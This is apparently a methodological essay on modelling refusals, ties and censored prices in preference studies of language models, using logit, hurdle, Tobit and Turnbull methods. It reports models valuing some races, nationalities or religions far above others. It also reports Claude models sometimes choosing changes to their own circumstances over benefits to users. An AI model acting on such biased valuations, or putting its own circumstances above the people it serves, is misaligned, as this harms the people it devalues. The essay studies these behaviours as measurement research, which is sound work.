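A forced choice would also produce the middle row if the model gave the same letter in both orders on every question it now refuses. Forcing would then remove the refusals from the data, but the estimate would still treat them as ties. If the model instead leaned towards honesty on those questions, the estimate would be higher, and forcing would have revealed a useful preference. The case for forcing therefore depends on whether the model's answers follow the content of the options or just their order, which researchers can check by reporting the results for each order separately.

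Researchers can also reduce refusals through the wording of their questions. In an online discussion of the paper, the lead author explained that the team had asked about saving people from terminal illness, rather than about preferring people from one country, to avoid refusals. Several phrasings of the question gave very similar results. Choosing the wording this way was a sensible precaution, but it means that the models' willingness to answer depended partly on which questions the researchers asked.

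### The dispute over GPT-4o's exchange rates

That discussion was mostly about what the exchange rates mean. One critic pointed out that readers who learn that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will expect it to act that way, perhaps by giving military advice that sacrifices Americans or accepting more workplace deaths in a company whose staff were American. The experiments didn't test for such behavior. A second commenter added that a person facing such a question might reject its premise, or prefer to do nothing, and then pick a letter only because the format required one.

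The lead author replied that behavioural economists commonly use forced choices, and that a random utility model correctly represents an arbitrary pick as indifference. This is a good answer if the chooser finds the options equal, but less good if the chooser finds both unacceptable. A doctor asked which of two patients to kill might pick each half the time, and equal utilities would then describe how the doctor ranks the patients. But the data wouldn't show that the doctor would much rather kill neither, because forced choices between two options measure only the difference between them, not how either compares with doing nothing.

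A third critic reran some of the experiments with the team's released code and suspected that the models were misreading the question. The original wording asks which of two states of the world the model prefers, for example one in which 600 Christians survive a terminal illness or one in which 500 Muslims do. It doesn't mention what happens to the other group. The critic added this explicitly, so that choosing to save one group meant that the other died. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one:

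| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the inequality disappeared. The critic argued that, under the original wording, a model may be judging which piece of news it would rather hear. For instance, news that an American has survived malaria suggests that malaria has become a problem in America, so someone who values American and Nigerian lives equally could still consider it worse news than the same report about a Nigerian.

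The lead author accepted that the prompts were meant to elicit preferences between states of the world, relative to an assumed baseline. If the new wording describes different states, the utilities needn't match. On the malaria example, the author replied that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so a report of such a case gives no special information about any one country. The author also argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die", which the team had tried in some prompts, makes the alternatives clear enough. The critic questioned whether the published chart used that phrase, and they did not resolve this. The author agreed that models have no single utility function, and reported that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

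That last reply weakens the strongest possible claim for forced choice, that it uncovers the preference behind the refusal. If the exchange rate falls when the model reasons or is told explicitly who dies, the quick answer is only one of several candidates for the model's real preference. Someone interested in quick decisions might still want that answer. The rate measured after reasoning seems more relevant to decisions that an AI agent would reason about first.

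These results don't contradict the robustness checks, because exchange rates are very sensitive to small shifts in utility. If the logarithmic curves have a slope of 0.1, a shift of 0.13 turns a rate of 6.2 into 1.7. On a scale that runs from about −3 to 3, such a shift would barely affect the correlation between two sets of utilities. Forced choices can therefore produce a reliable ranking even when the exchange rates calculated from the same answers are unreliable.

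Wording can also change whether a value looks protected. In one of the critic's trials, GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of preferring $30 to saving a person's life when saving the life was option A. With the order reversed, it almost always chose the life. Averaged over both orders, it chose the money about a third of the time, which makes $30 and a life seem similar in value. When the critic stated explicitly that taking the money meant the person died, the model chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order.

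The first of these results is shaky. The lead author ran the prompt and found a chance above 95% that the model would choose the life, while the critic's repeats ranged from about 60% for the money to 90% for the life. In the full experiment, the sums of money ranked near the bottom anyway. Even so, the comparison shows that order averaging can make a position effect look like a willingness to trade, and that any surprising exchange rate is worth checking against a more explicit question.

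In October 2025, an independent replication applied a similar method to newer models. Unequal rates also appeared in models other than GPT-4o, but the pattern varied. GPT-5 valued racial groups almost equally except for white people, whose lives it valued at about a twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at an eighth of black lives and an eighteenth of South Asian lives. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex.

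Some of the new rates were far more extreme than the original ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued the life of an undocumented immigrant at about 7,000 times that of an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Here too, the ranking is more reliable than the number. Repeating the comparison with the deaths spelled out, as the critic did for GPT-4o, would show how much the number depends on the wording.

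## The case for treating a refusal as an answer

Researchers who force every choice never learn when the model would rather have declined. On the second of the four views, this information matters because declining is a behavior with its own causes, so the analysis should estimate its probability together with those of A and B.

The statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper made this argument in 1967, when they complained that a method with no room for ties wastes the information in "no preference" answers. Developers who train language models on pairs of responses usually discard pairs of about equal quality. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added such pairs to the training data. When they marked one response in each pair as the winner, the models' translations and summaries got worse. They saw no such decline when they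 marked the pairs as ties.

Researchers who agree that a refusal needs a probability must still choose a formula for it. Campbell and Erdem (2018), in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments*, argue that researchers, particularly in health, have paid too little attention to this choice. For the third invented model, the choice of formula changes the price of a lie from thousands of dollars to trillions.

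### Three models of declining

The simplest approach treats declining as a third option with its own utility, u(O). If all three options have independent Gumbel noise, the logit formula gains one term:

P(A) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(O))]

The formulas for B and for declining have the same denominator. Statisticians call this opt-out model a multinomial logit. Under it, a chooser declines when neither A nor B is good enough. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2008) list three standard models for surveys with a "none of these" answer, and all three are kinds of multinomial logit.

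Tie models start from a different cause, the difficulty of telling two options apart. Rao and Kupper supposed that a judge perceives the difference between two items with some noise, and reports no preference whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold τ. With Δ for the utility gap u(A) − u(B), this gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − τ))) and P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ + τ))

and the neutral answer takes whatever probability is left. R. R. Davidson's version from 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The three answers then have probabilities in these proportions:

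A : B : neither = exp(u(A)) : exp(u(B)) : δ exp([u(A) + u(B)]/2)

In both versions, neutral answers are most common when the options are equally good. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that Davidson's model gives equally good options a probability δ/(2 + δ) of tying, so δ = 2 means a tie half the time. The two versions differ in how fast ties become rarer as the gap between the options widens. If both give 50% ties at a gap of zero, then at a gap of 4 Davidson's formula gives 21% ties and Rao and Kupper's gives 5%.

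A hurdle model has two stages. The chooser first decides whether to answer at all, and only then which option to take:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + hz)))

P(A) = [1 − P(refuse)] × 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Here z is whatever triggers refusals, g sets how common they are without it, and h sets how strongly z triggers them. A researcher who suspects that a model refuses when asked to trade honesty for money could make z the size of the payment.

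Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, applied a statistical model of this kind to language models. They asked a language model to compare two texts and name the features on which they differed. The first stage of the statistical model gives the probability that the language model mentions a feature, which grows with the gap between the texts. The second stage gives the probability that it ranks one text higher. They tested a variant on two sets of student essays, with four language models as judges. Mentions were predicted better when their probability depended on the gap than when each feature had a fixed rate, but the squared error fell by only 3% to 23%, so the closeness of the texts explains some, but not most, of a language model's omissions.

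Arnaudo and colleagues also prove that Davidson's model is a hurdle model with a trigger that depends only on the gap. Rao and Kupper's is not a hurdle model. The opt-out model can be rewritten as one, with the log-odds of answering equal to ln[exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] − u(O), which measures how attractive the pair is as a whole. These models therefore differ in the cause they assign to refusals, and researchers can vary the causes one at a time.

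### Telling the models apart

Suppose that a good outcome has a utility of 2, a bad one −2, and declining 0. Take Davidson's model with δ = 2, and a hurdle model that refuses 5% of ordinary questions but 80% of those that offer money for a lie. The predicted rates of declining are:

| Pair | Opt-out model | Davidson's tie model | Hurdle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good outcomes | 6% | 50% | 5% |
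| Two equally bad outcomes | 79% | 50% | 5% |
| One good and one bad | 12% | 21% | 5% |
| The same gap, with money offered for a lie | 12% | 21% | 80% |

Three plots would show which pattern a real model follows. The first plots the refusal rate against the utility of the better option, among pairs with similar gaps in utility. The opt-out model predicts a falling curve. The second plots the refusal rate against the gap, and the curve should peak at zero if a tie model is right. The third plots the refusal rate against the amount offered, with separate curves for pairs that involve the suspected protected value and pairs that don't. The hurdle model predicts a rise only for pairs that involve it. The utilities for these plots should come from answered questions or from separate forced choices. If refusals helped to set the utilities, the plots would partly confirm whatever model the researchers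 had assumed.

Shoppers seem to fit the opt-out model better than a tie model. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, found that people's use of a "none" answer depended more on how attractive the products were than on how hard the decision was. The same may not be true of language models. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models questions about preferences that they could not answer from the information supplied. The models answered anyway by making predictable assumptions, such as breaking ties by a fixed order of priority. Offering an explicit "uncertain" answer stopped this only in some settings. A low rate of neutral answers is therefore poor evidence that a model has clear preferences.

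On a ladder of offers, the models predict different curves. As the donation rises, accepting becomes more attractive, so opt-outs should become rarer. Ties should peak at the exchange rate and then fall, and a hurdle triggered by the price should give refusals that keep rising. Fitting each model to all 120 of the third invented model's replies gives these expected numbers of refusals out of 20:

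| Donation | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | Price of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual refusals | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 19 | |
| Opt-out model | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | $7 trillion |
| Davidson's tie model | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 14 | $72,000 |
| Hurdle triggered by price | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 19 | $9,000 |

The opt-out model fits the data badly. It gives refusing to answer and rejecting the offer each a fixed utility, so the ratio of refusals to rejections should be the same at every donation. Instead, it climbs from 4 refusals and 16 rejections to 19 refusals and no rejections. Davidson's model fits better but predicts that refusals start to fall at the largest donations. Its price is close to the $74,000 that came from counting each refusal as half an acceptance and half a rejection because, as Firth and colleagues explain, the model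 scores each option by its wins plus half its ties.

With one extra parameter, the hurdle makes the data about 20,000 times more probable than Davidson's model does. This is weaker evidence for the hurdle than it looks, because the trigger was chosen to match the refusals. An opt-out model in which the utility of declining may rise with the donation fits nearly as well, and puts the price at about $18,000. One ladder can't show why larger sums bring more refusals, but offering the same sums for an hour of tedious work would help explain it. If refusals rise there too, the money is the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger is probably money offered for a lie.

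### When dropping refusals does no harm

Most researchers simply drop refusals. Under the opt-out model, that is legitimate. Dividing the formula for P(A) by the one for P(B) cancels the shared denominator:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(u(A) − u(B))

The odds of A against B don't depend on the utility of declining. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because of it, an ordinary two-option logit fitted to the answers that remain after dropping refusals estimates the right utilities. Train (2010), in *Logit*, recounts that R. Duncan Luce originally derived the logit formula by assuming this property.

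Davidson's model gives the same odds among the answers that pick a side as if the refusals had been dropped. The hurdle model does too, as long as its two stages share no parameters, which is why its price of $9,000 matches the one from ignoring the refusals. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping the ties does change the odds. If the model gives 50% ties between equal options, true odds of 2 to 1 look like 2.8 to 1 once the ties are gone. Equal options still look equal, though, so neither the ranking nor the even point changes. Mahajan and colleagues dropped the "equal" and "depends" answers before ranking values, which would not change the ranking under any of these models.

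Dropping refusals always reduces precision. The third invented model leaves 50 usable answers out of 120, with only one at $1 million, and Fieller's interval for the price runs from about $2,000 to $300,000. Even an interval this wide helps to test the models. If the opt-out model were right, the fits with and without refusals should roughly agree, but the fit with refusals gives $7 trillion, which is far outside the interval.

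The independence result depends on independent noise. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) gives a standard counterexample in which commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus, identical except for colour, becomes available. If the commuters had split evenly before, the logit formula would now give each option a third. It is more sensible to expect half to drive and a quarter to take each bus, because whatever makes someone favour one bus on a given day also makes them favour the other.

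Refusing to answer may be a repainted version of turning the offer down. Both avoid the lie, so anything in the wording that makes lying seem worse favours both. A nested logit allows for this by putting similar options in a group, or nest, with correlated noise. With L for the lie, H for turning it down and R for refusing,

P(L) = exp(u(L)) / [exp(u(L)) + S^λ], where S = exp(u(H)/λ) + exp(u(R)/λ)

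H and R share the remaining probability in proportion to exp(u(H)/λ) and exp(u(R)/λ). At λ = 1, the noise in H and R is independent and the model is the multinomial logit again. As λ approaches zero, the noise in H and R becomes the same.

If all three utilities are zero and λ is 0.25, the model lies 46% of the time, turns the offer down 27% of the time and refuses 27% of the time. Once the researchers drop the refusals, it appears to favour the lie by 63% to 37%, although a forced choice would split evenly. A probit model, which uses normally distributed noise with any pattern of correlation, gives nearly the same share for the lie, 62%, when the noise in H and R has a correlation of 0.9.

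With the first invented model's slope of 1.74, that error would halve the estimated price of a lie. If refusals outnumbered rejections nine to one, the estimate would be about a tenth of the true price. The error grows with the refusal rate, so a model that often refuses because it dislikes the lie could appear cheap to bribe.

Even when options are correlated, the odds of A against B don't depend on the opt-out if A and B share a nest and the opt-out stands alone, or if all three share a nest. The odds do depend on it when declining resembles only one of the two options. That seems unlikely when the options are two brands of coffee, but it should be the default suspicion when the choice is between keeping and breaking a rule. The online textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* warns that independence can fail when the analysis omits important variables, and a model's aversion to the subject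 of the question is easy to omit.

### Asking twice

An opt-out gives no direct information about whether the chooser prefers A or B. Brazell and colleagues studied a remedy called dual response, in which participants first have to choose one of the products, then choose again with "none" on the list. In simulations, this gave more precise estimates than a single question with an opt-out. In two surveys, adding or removing the opt-out produced little systematic violation of independence. However, Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that the presence of an opt-out can matter even when nobody selects it.

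*Opt-out experiments with forced choice follow-up*, a tutorial from the survey software company SurveyEngine, uses the opposite order. It offers the opt-out first and asks only people who take it to make a forced choice. This order seems better suited to language models because it records a refusal before any pressure to answer and adds questions only where the model declined.

The follow-up would be valuable for the third invented model, which refused 19 times at $1 million and accepted once. Suppose the researchers insist on an answer in the 19 cases it refused. If the model picks the lie in 15 of them, its total is 16 acceptances out of 20, and the refusals had hidden a tendency to choose the money. If it picks the lie in two, its total is 3 out of 20, and there's little sign that it would lie for $1 million. Both results are compatible with the original counts. The follow-up also lets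 the researchers check directly whether refusals depend on the preference being measured, which they can't do from the refusals alone for any of the three models.

Researchers can ask a language model the two questions in separate conversations, which they can't do with a person, so that the first answer doesn't affect the second. But then they can compare only the rates, because the noise differs between conversations and no forced answer can be matched to a particular refusal. Asking both questions in one conversation links the answers, but the model may then give a second answer that is consistent with its refusal, or refuse again. Running both versions would show how much the choice between them affects the results.

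Dual response also provides evidence for two-stage models. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues asked people to pick their preferred product and then whether they would actually buy it. A limited budget affected the second answer but not the first, which suggests that people judged affordability separately from preference. A language model might likewise judge which outcome it prefers separately from whether it should take part in the choice. Some results suggest this, such as the finding in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that 11 of 13 models kept the same ranking of information sources when they could abstain.

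### Doing nothing as a zero point

A forced choice can't show that the chooser would rather have neither option. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test that addresses this by including opt-outs among the options. Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Most tasks were ordinary requests of varying difficulty and harmfulness, but some were opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". An opt-out was one of the two options in some pairs, rather than a third option in every pair.

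After 75 rounds of comparisons, Anthropic calculated an Elo rating for each task, a score used in chess that rises with each win and falls with each loss. It set the average rating of the opt-out tasks to zero. Ratings were below zero for 87.2% of harmful tasks, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. Of the positive and ambiguous tasks together, 90% were above zero.

This improves on a ranking, because a negative rating means the model would usually rather do nothing than do the task. But the model chooses a typical opt-out over a task rated just below zero only slightly more than half the time, so 87.2% isn't a refusal rate. The zero is also an average over differently worded opt-outs. If "Discontinue this interaction" rates well below "Do nothing", the model would usually choose a task rated between them over discontinuing, but would usually choose doing nothing over that task.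 Anthropic also doesn't explain how it scored replies that refused both tasks, which seem likely when both are harmful.

The design could also test the opt-out model. Suppose an AI chooses doing nothing over each of two tasks 80% of the time. Each task's utility is then about 1.4 below zero, and if the AI may choose either task or decline, the opt-out model predicts that it will decline two-thirds of the time. A much higher or lower rate would mean that refusing a question isn't the same as preferring to do nothing.

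### Extra parameters and trained refusals

Modelling refusals adds parameters, which can make almost any data fit, but how serious this objection is depends on the model. A tie model adds only one parameter to the hundreds that a large utility fit already estimates, and a hurdle model with a single trigger adds two. But giving every pair its own refusal rate would fit the refusals perfectly without helping to predict refusals on new pairs. Researchers can test for this by holding back some pairs and checking whether the model predicts their refusals, as they already do for choices.

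A more serious objection is that refusals may reflect training policy rather than value. A company may train its model to avoid certain topics, whatever the model would choose. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) trained small models on added examples of declining. Examples that declined in words produced no replies that could be read as multiple-choice answers, while examples that used the letter of an "unknown" option fitted the format. So even the way a model declines can come from its training. Anthropic concedes more broadly that many of the behaviours it measured in Claude Opus 4 are sensitive to training and to the setting.

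This objection is a good reason not to read the utility of declining as a value. If Claude Opus 4 picks "Do nothing" over a harmful task because of a trained rule, the zero point partly measures the rule. But the objection is also a reason to use the hurdle model, which puts the rule in a separate stage and keeps it out of the utilities. Forcing a choice between A and B doesn't remove the influence of training, which shapes that choice too. The source of a refusal also may not matter for predicting what a model will do when it's free to decline.

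The hurdle doesn't show why a model refuses. Either a ban on discussing bribes or a firm unwillingness to take one could produce 19 refusals at $1 million. Changing the question in a way that should affect only one of these might show which is responsible. If replacing "bribe" with "donation" removes the refusals, a rule about wording is the more likely cause. Swapping the order of the options is also a useful check, because that alone nearly eliminated refusals to one of Mikaelson and colleagues' questions.

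## The case for recording a bound

The second invented model turned down every donation but never refused to answer, so there are no refusals to model. On the third of the four views, the researchers should report only that its price for a lie is above $1 million.

Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies above or below some limit. If a medical trial ends after five years, a patient who is still alive has a survival time of more than five years. Dropping that patient would make the treatment look worse than it is, and so would recording a death at five years. Researchers can make the same two mistakes with exchange rates. Dropping the models that refuse every offer removes the highest exchange rates from the data, and recording the top offer as those models' exchange rate understates it.

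### What each answer contributes

A censored value still carries information, and the likelihood can use it. Let F(t) be the probability that a price is at most t, and f(t) the matching density. Each observation then multiplies the likelihood by one factor:

| What the answers show about the price | Name | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| It is t | Exact | f(t) |
| It is above c | Right-censored | 1 − F(c) |
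| It is below c | Left-censored | F(c) |
| It is between a and b | Interval-censored | F(b) − F(a) |

Interval-censoring is common with language models because many of them switch abruptly from rejecting one offer to accepting the next.

When researchers question one model repeatedly, they can treat its price as varying from trial to trial. An acceptance shows that the price on that trial was at or below the offer, and a rejection shows that it was above. The second model's likelihood is therefore

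L = [1 − F($10)]²⁰ × [1 − F($100)]²⁰ × … × [1 − F($1 million)]²⁰

If F is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the donation, this is the logit model again, and the even point is the median price. Recording a bound therefore uses the same likelihood as the fit whose estimate diverged to infinity, but the researchers report which prices the answers rule out instead of maximizing the likelihood.

### What 120 rejections show

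If the second model accepted $1 million half the time, the chance of 20 rejections in a row would be about one in a million. The claim that its even point lies above $1 million is therefore very safe. Five rejections in a row would have a 3% chance at the same acceptance rate, which is already low enough to pass a conventional test.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they may not be. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. The model then nearly always repeats its most likely answer, so 20 identical replies provide little more evidence than one. Changing the order and wording is a better test than repeating the same prompt.

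If the trials are independent and the acceptance rate never falls as the offer rises, rejections at high offers are also evidence about lower offers. The 95% upper limit on the acceptance rate is about 14% at $1 million. It is 3.7% at $1,000, where 80 rejections count as evidence, and 2.5% at $10, where all 120 do.

A researcher might want a stronger bound than $1 million. The log-odds of a 14% acceptance rate are −1.8. If the second model's curve rose as steeply as the first model's, by 1.74 per tenfold increase, it would need about another 1.05 powers of ten to reach an even chance. That puts the even point above $11 million, and using the rejections at the lower offers as well raises the bound to $15 million. But the result depends heavily on the slope:

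| Assumed slope per tenfold increase | Even point is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $330 billion |
| 1 | $210 million |
| 1.6 | $20 million |
| 1.74 | $15 million |
| 3 | $4.2 million |
| 10 | $1.5 million |

The row for 1.6 uses the first model's slope across only its four middle offers, and this small change raises the bound by $5 million. We can't tell from the second model's answers which row is right, because unanimous rejections fit every slope equally well. As the assumed slope grows, the bound falls towards $1 million but never below it, so "above $1 million" holds for any rising curve. The claim "above $15 million" also depends on the slope taken from the first model.

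### Means, medians and censored prices

A bound is awkward when researchers want to summarise several models. Suppose they put the hospital question to seven other models. Five have prices of $2,000, $5,000, $12,000, $50,000 and $400,000, and two reject every offer up to $1 million. The average price depends almost entirely on what the researchers do with those two:

| How the two censored prices enter | Mean | Median |
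|---|---|---|
| Left out | $94,000 | $12,000 |
| As $1 million | $353,000 | $50,000 |
| As $10 million | $2.9 million | $50,000 |
| As $1 billion | $286 million | $50,000 |

The median depends only on the order of the prices, so it stays at $50,000 no matter how far above $1 million the two missing prices are. It changes if the researchers drop the two models, and it can't be determined when half or more of the prices are above the limit. The same arithmetic applies to an average over several goods for one model.

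The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958 to study household spending, fits a bell curve to exact and censored values together. Here y is the logarithm of a price, c the logarithm of the top offer, and μ and σ the curve's mean and standard deviation:

log L = Σ log[φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ] + Σ log[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]

The first sum covers the exact prices and the second covers the censored ones. Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Researchers can let μ depend on features of the models, such as their size. If every price is known only to lie between two neighbouring offers, a and b, each term becomes log[Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)], and the method is called interval regression.

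The Tobit model, fitted to the seven AI models, gives a median price of about $100,000 and a mean of about $15 million. The mean is 38 times the highest price among the five traders, and it comes from the upper tail of the assumed bell curve, where there are no exact prices. With a logistic curve instead, the mean would be infinite. Tobit is useful for learning whether larger models tend to have higher prices, but it can't determine the non-traders' prices.

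An estimator that the statistician Bruce Turnbull published in 1976 avoids assuming a curve. It finds the share of prices in each gap between offers that makes the answers most probable. For the first invented model, which accepted 0, 1, 4, 11, 17 and 20 times, the five gaps receive 5%, 15%, 35%, 30% and 15%. The median price is then somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. The mean is between $18,000 and $184,000, depending on whether prices sit at the bottom or the top of their gaps. (The fitted logit curve, by contrast, implies an infinite mean price even for this model, because its chance of rejecting an offer falls too slowly as the offer grows.)

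Turnbull's estimator still assumes that acceptance doesn't fall as the offer rises. If a model accepted 4 of 20 offers at $1,000 but 2 of 20 at $10,000, the estimator would pool them and give both an acceptance rate of 15%. For the second invented model, it accurately puts all the probability above $1 million but gives no information about how that probability is distributed.

### People who pay nothing or give up no time

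Economists have long used these methods in contingent valuation, where they ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner lake. They often ask each person about two prices. Someone who accepts a $20 tax is then asked about $40, and someone who rejects it is asked about $10. Two acceptances put the person's value above $40, two rejections put it below $10, and one of each puts it between the two prices. Each person supplies one censored observation, and the analyst combines these observations with the factors above.

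Many people would pay nothing at all. An ordinary logit has no place for them, and its curve instead spreads some people over negative amounts. In 1997 the economist Bengt Kriström proposed a spike model, which puts a lump of probability at exactly zero:

F(0) = 1 / (1 + exp(α)), and F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − βt)) for t above zero

To estimate the spike, the survey also asks whether the person would pay anything. Someone who would pay nothing contributes F(0) to the likelihood, someone who would pay something but less than t contributes F(t) − F(0), and someone who would pay t contributes 1 − F(t). With α = 1 and β = 0.05 per dollar, 27% of people would pay nothing and the average payment is ln(1 + e)/0.05, or about $26. Without the spike, the same curve gives an average of $20, because it treats those 27% as wanting to be paid.

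For non-traders, the spike belongs at the other end. Let s be the share of choosers who would accept no sum, and G(t) the share of the rest whose price is at most t. The probability of accepting is then

P(accept t) = (1 − s) × G(t)

Among the seven models, s could be anything from zero to two-sevenths, since the two non-traders may simply have prices above $1 million.

In the time trade-off, health economists ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some illness. An answer of eight years gives the illness a value of 0.8. Some people, called non-traders, won't give up any time, and analysts often record a value of 1 for them, as if the illness didn't matter. But if the least they could give up was six months, their refusal shows only that the value is between 0.95 and 1. As an exchange rate, this means a year of life is worth at least as much to them as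 relief from 20 years of the illness. It may be worth far more, but recording 1 treats it as worth infinitely more.

At the opposite end, a widely used version of the time trade-off can't record values below −1 for conditions that people consider worse than death. Analysts often treat answers at −1 as left-censored and fit a Tobit model.

### Does acceptance rise with the offer?

A bound depends mainly on the assumption that a chooser who turns down an offer would also turn down a smaller one. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They used GPT-5.5 to check that each set's seven versions ran from worst to best, and kept 100 of the 146 sets.

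The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder. Each comparison had 20 forced choices, ten in each order. This gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model, showing how often each version beat a given statement. A curve passed as monotone if its win rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. For the six models tested both with and without reasoning, the shares were:

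| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially the weakest, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. The failures don't seem to come from misjudging the ladders, because the models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder about 97% of the time.

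These results are weaker evidence against bounds than they look, because one extra loss in 20 trials is enough to fail a curve. If a model's true win rates at two neighbouring steps were 50% and 60%, independent random trials would show a fall about one time in five, and over six such steps at least one fall would be more likely than not. Ajayi and colleagues ran their trials at temperature zero, so random noise probably explains fewer of the failures than this suggests. They also report that the closest monotone curve fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.93, so most failures seem to be dips in a broader trend.

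The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of monotone curves but the lowest share with a statistically significant trend (58%), so some of its curves may pass because the model gave the same answer at every step. Flat curves don't invalidate a bound, which requires only that acceptance doesn't fall, but they do mean that a high score isn't evidence of willingness to trade.

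The share of monotone curves also varied by subject. With reasoning on, it was 89% for life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. A bound on what a model would accept in exchange for lives therefore has better support than a bound on what it would accept in exchange for religious freedom.

None of this tests sums of money directly. Ajayi and colleagues used steps that differ in kind, and left out categories whose outcomes could vary only in quantity. Larger sums might produce more regular curves, since $10,000 is plainly more than $1,000, or they might produce dips if a model treats a very large payment as a bribe.

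A dip would do the most harm to a study that asked only about $1 million and assumed that the model would reject smaller offers too. The researchers studying the second invented model asked about all six amounts, and the model rejected each one. They need the assumption only for the amounts in between, so every amount is worth asking about even when the top offer already gives the bound. Whether a bound can also cover refusals depends on what the model would have chosen if it had answered.

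### Limits on the value of an hour

Current studies don't always report censored prices as bounds. In their study of what an hour's delay is worth in different countries, He and colleagues offered between $1 and $25. When a fitted price fell outside that range, they entered it as exactly $1 or $25, then averaged the prices by continent.

Under the original wording, the prices for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Large-3 hit the lower limit of $1 in some countries and the upper limit of $25 in others. Raising the low prices to $1 increases an average and cutting the high ones to $25 reduces it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It would be a lower bound if the prices had hit only the upper limit. Mistral-Large-3's average for Europe, $18.50, also includes its prices from the wording under which it always hit the upper limit, each counted as exactly $25. He and colleagues acknowledge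 that the limits may distort their estimates.

The method was better in a pilot that tried six ways of spacing the offers, where prices outside the range were recorded as ">25.0" or "<1.0". GLM-5.2's price for a user in Afghanistan was below $1 with every spacing, while its price for a user in Switzerland was between $10.90 and $13.50. Although the first price is only a bound, it shows that the model's price for the Swiss user's hour was over ten times as high.

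The pilot also shows that censoring can depend on details of the ladder. Mistral-Large-3's price for Switzerland was above $25 with 20 logarithmically spaced offers, but $17.10 with 49.

Higher offers might not have produced a price either. In another pilot, covering ten countries and offers of $20, $30 and $40, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted no more often at $40 than at $30. An average that counts its prices as $25 hides this lack of response from readers.

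### Trade-offs over model welfare

Anthropic's system cards report something closer to a bound. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes forced choices between a change to the model's own circumstances, such as a say in its training, and a benefit to users. The 50 benefits span five levels of magnitude. Some make the model more helpful and others prevent harm, from "a brief flicker of annoyance" to a cyberattack that seriously harms thousands of people. Each choice affects either one conversation or all of them.

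Claude Opus 4.8 rarely accepted harm in return for a change to its circumstances. It accepted harm on the level of ruining someone's day less than 10% of the time when the choice affected one conversation, and serious financial harm 17% of the time when the choice affected all conversations. If acceptance falls as the harm grows, the amount of harm it would accept half the time is below these levels. That amount is therefore left-censored, meaning we know only an upper bound for it, and looking at the model's choices at lower levels of harm would narrow the range.

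By contrast, when choices affected all conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the change to its circumstances 68% of the time even against the largest gain in helpfulness. The even point is therefore above the top of the ladder, and finding it would require testing larger gains. When choices affected one conversation, the figure was 24%, so the ladder extended past the even point.

Later cards describe the same pattern for harm. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that models "practically never" accept more harm than a brief annoyance, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the exception. The September card reports nearly the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both cards give rates of choice without converting them into exchange rates, which avoids inventing an exchange rate for a model that won't trade. To turn "practically never" into a numerical bound, a reader would also need the number of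 trials. For example, no acceptances in 2,000 trials would put the true rate below 0.15%.

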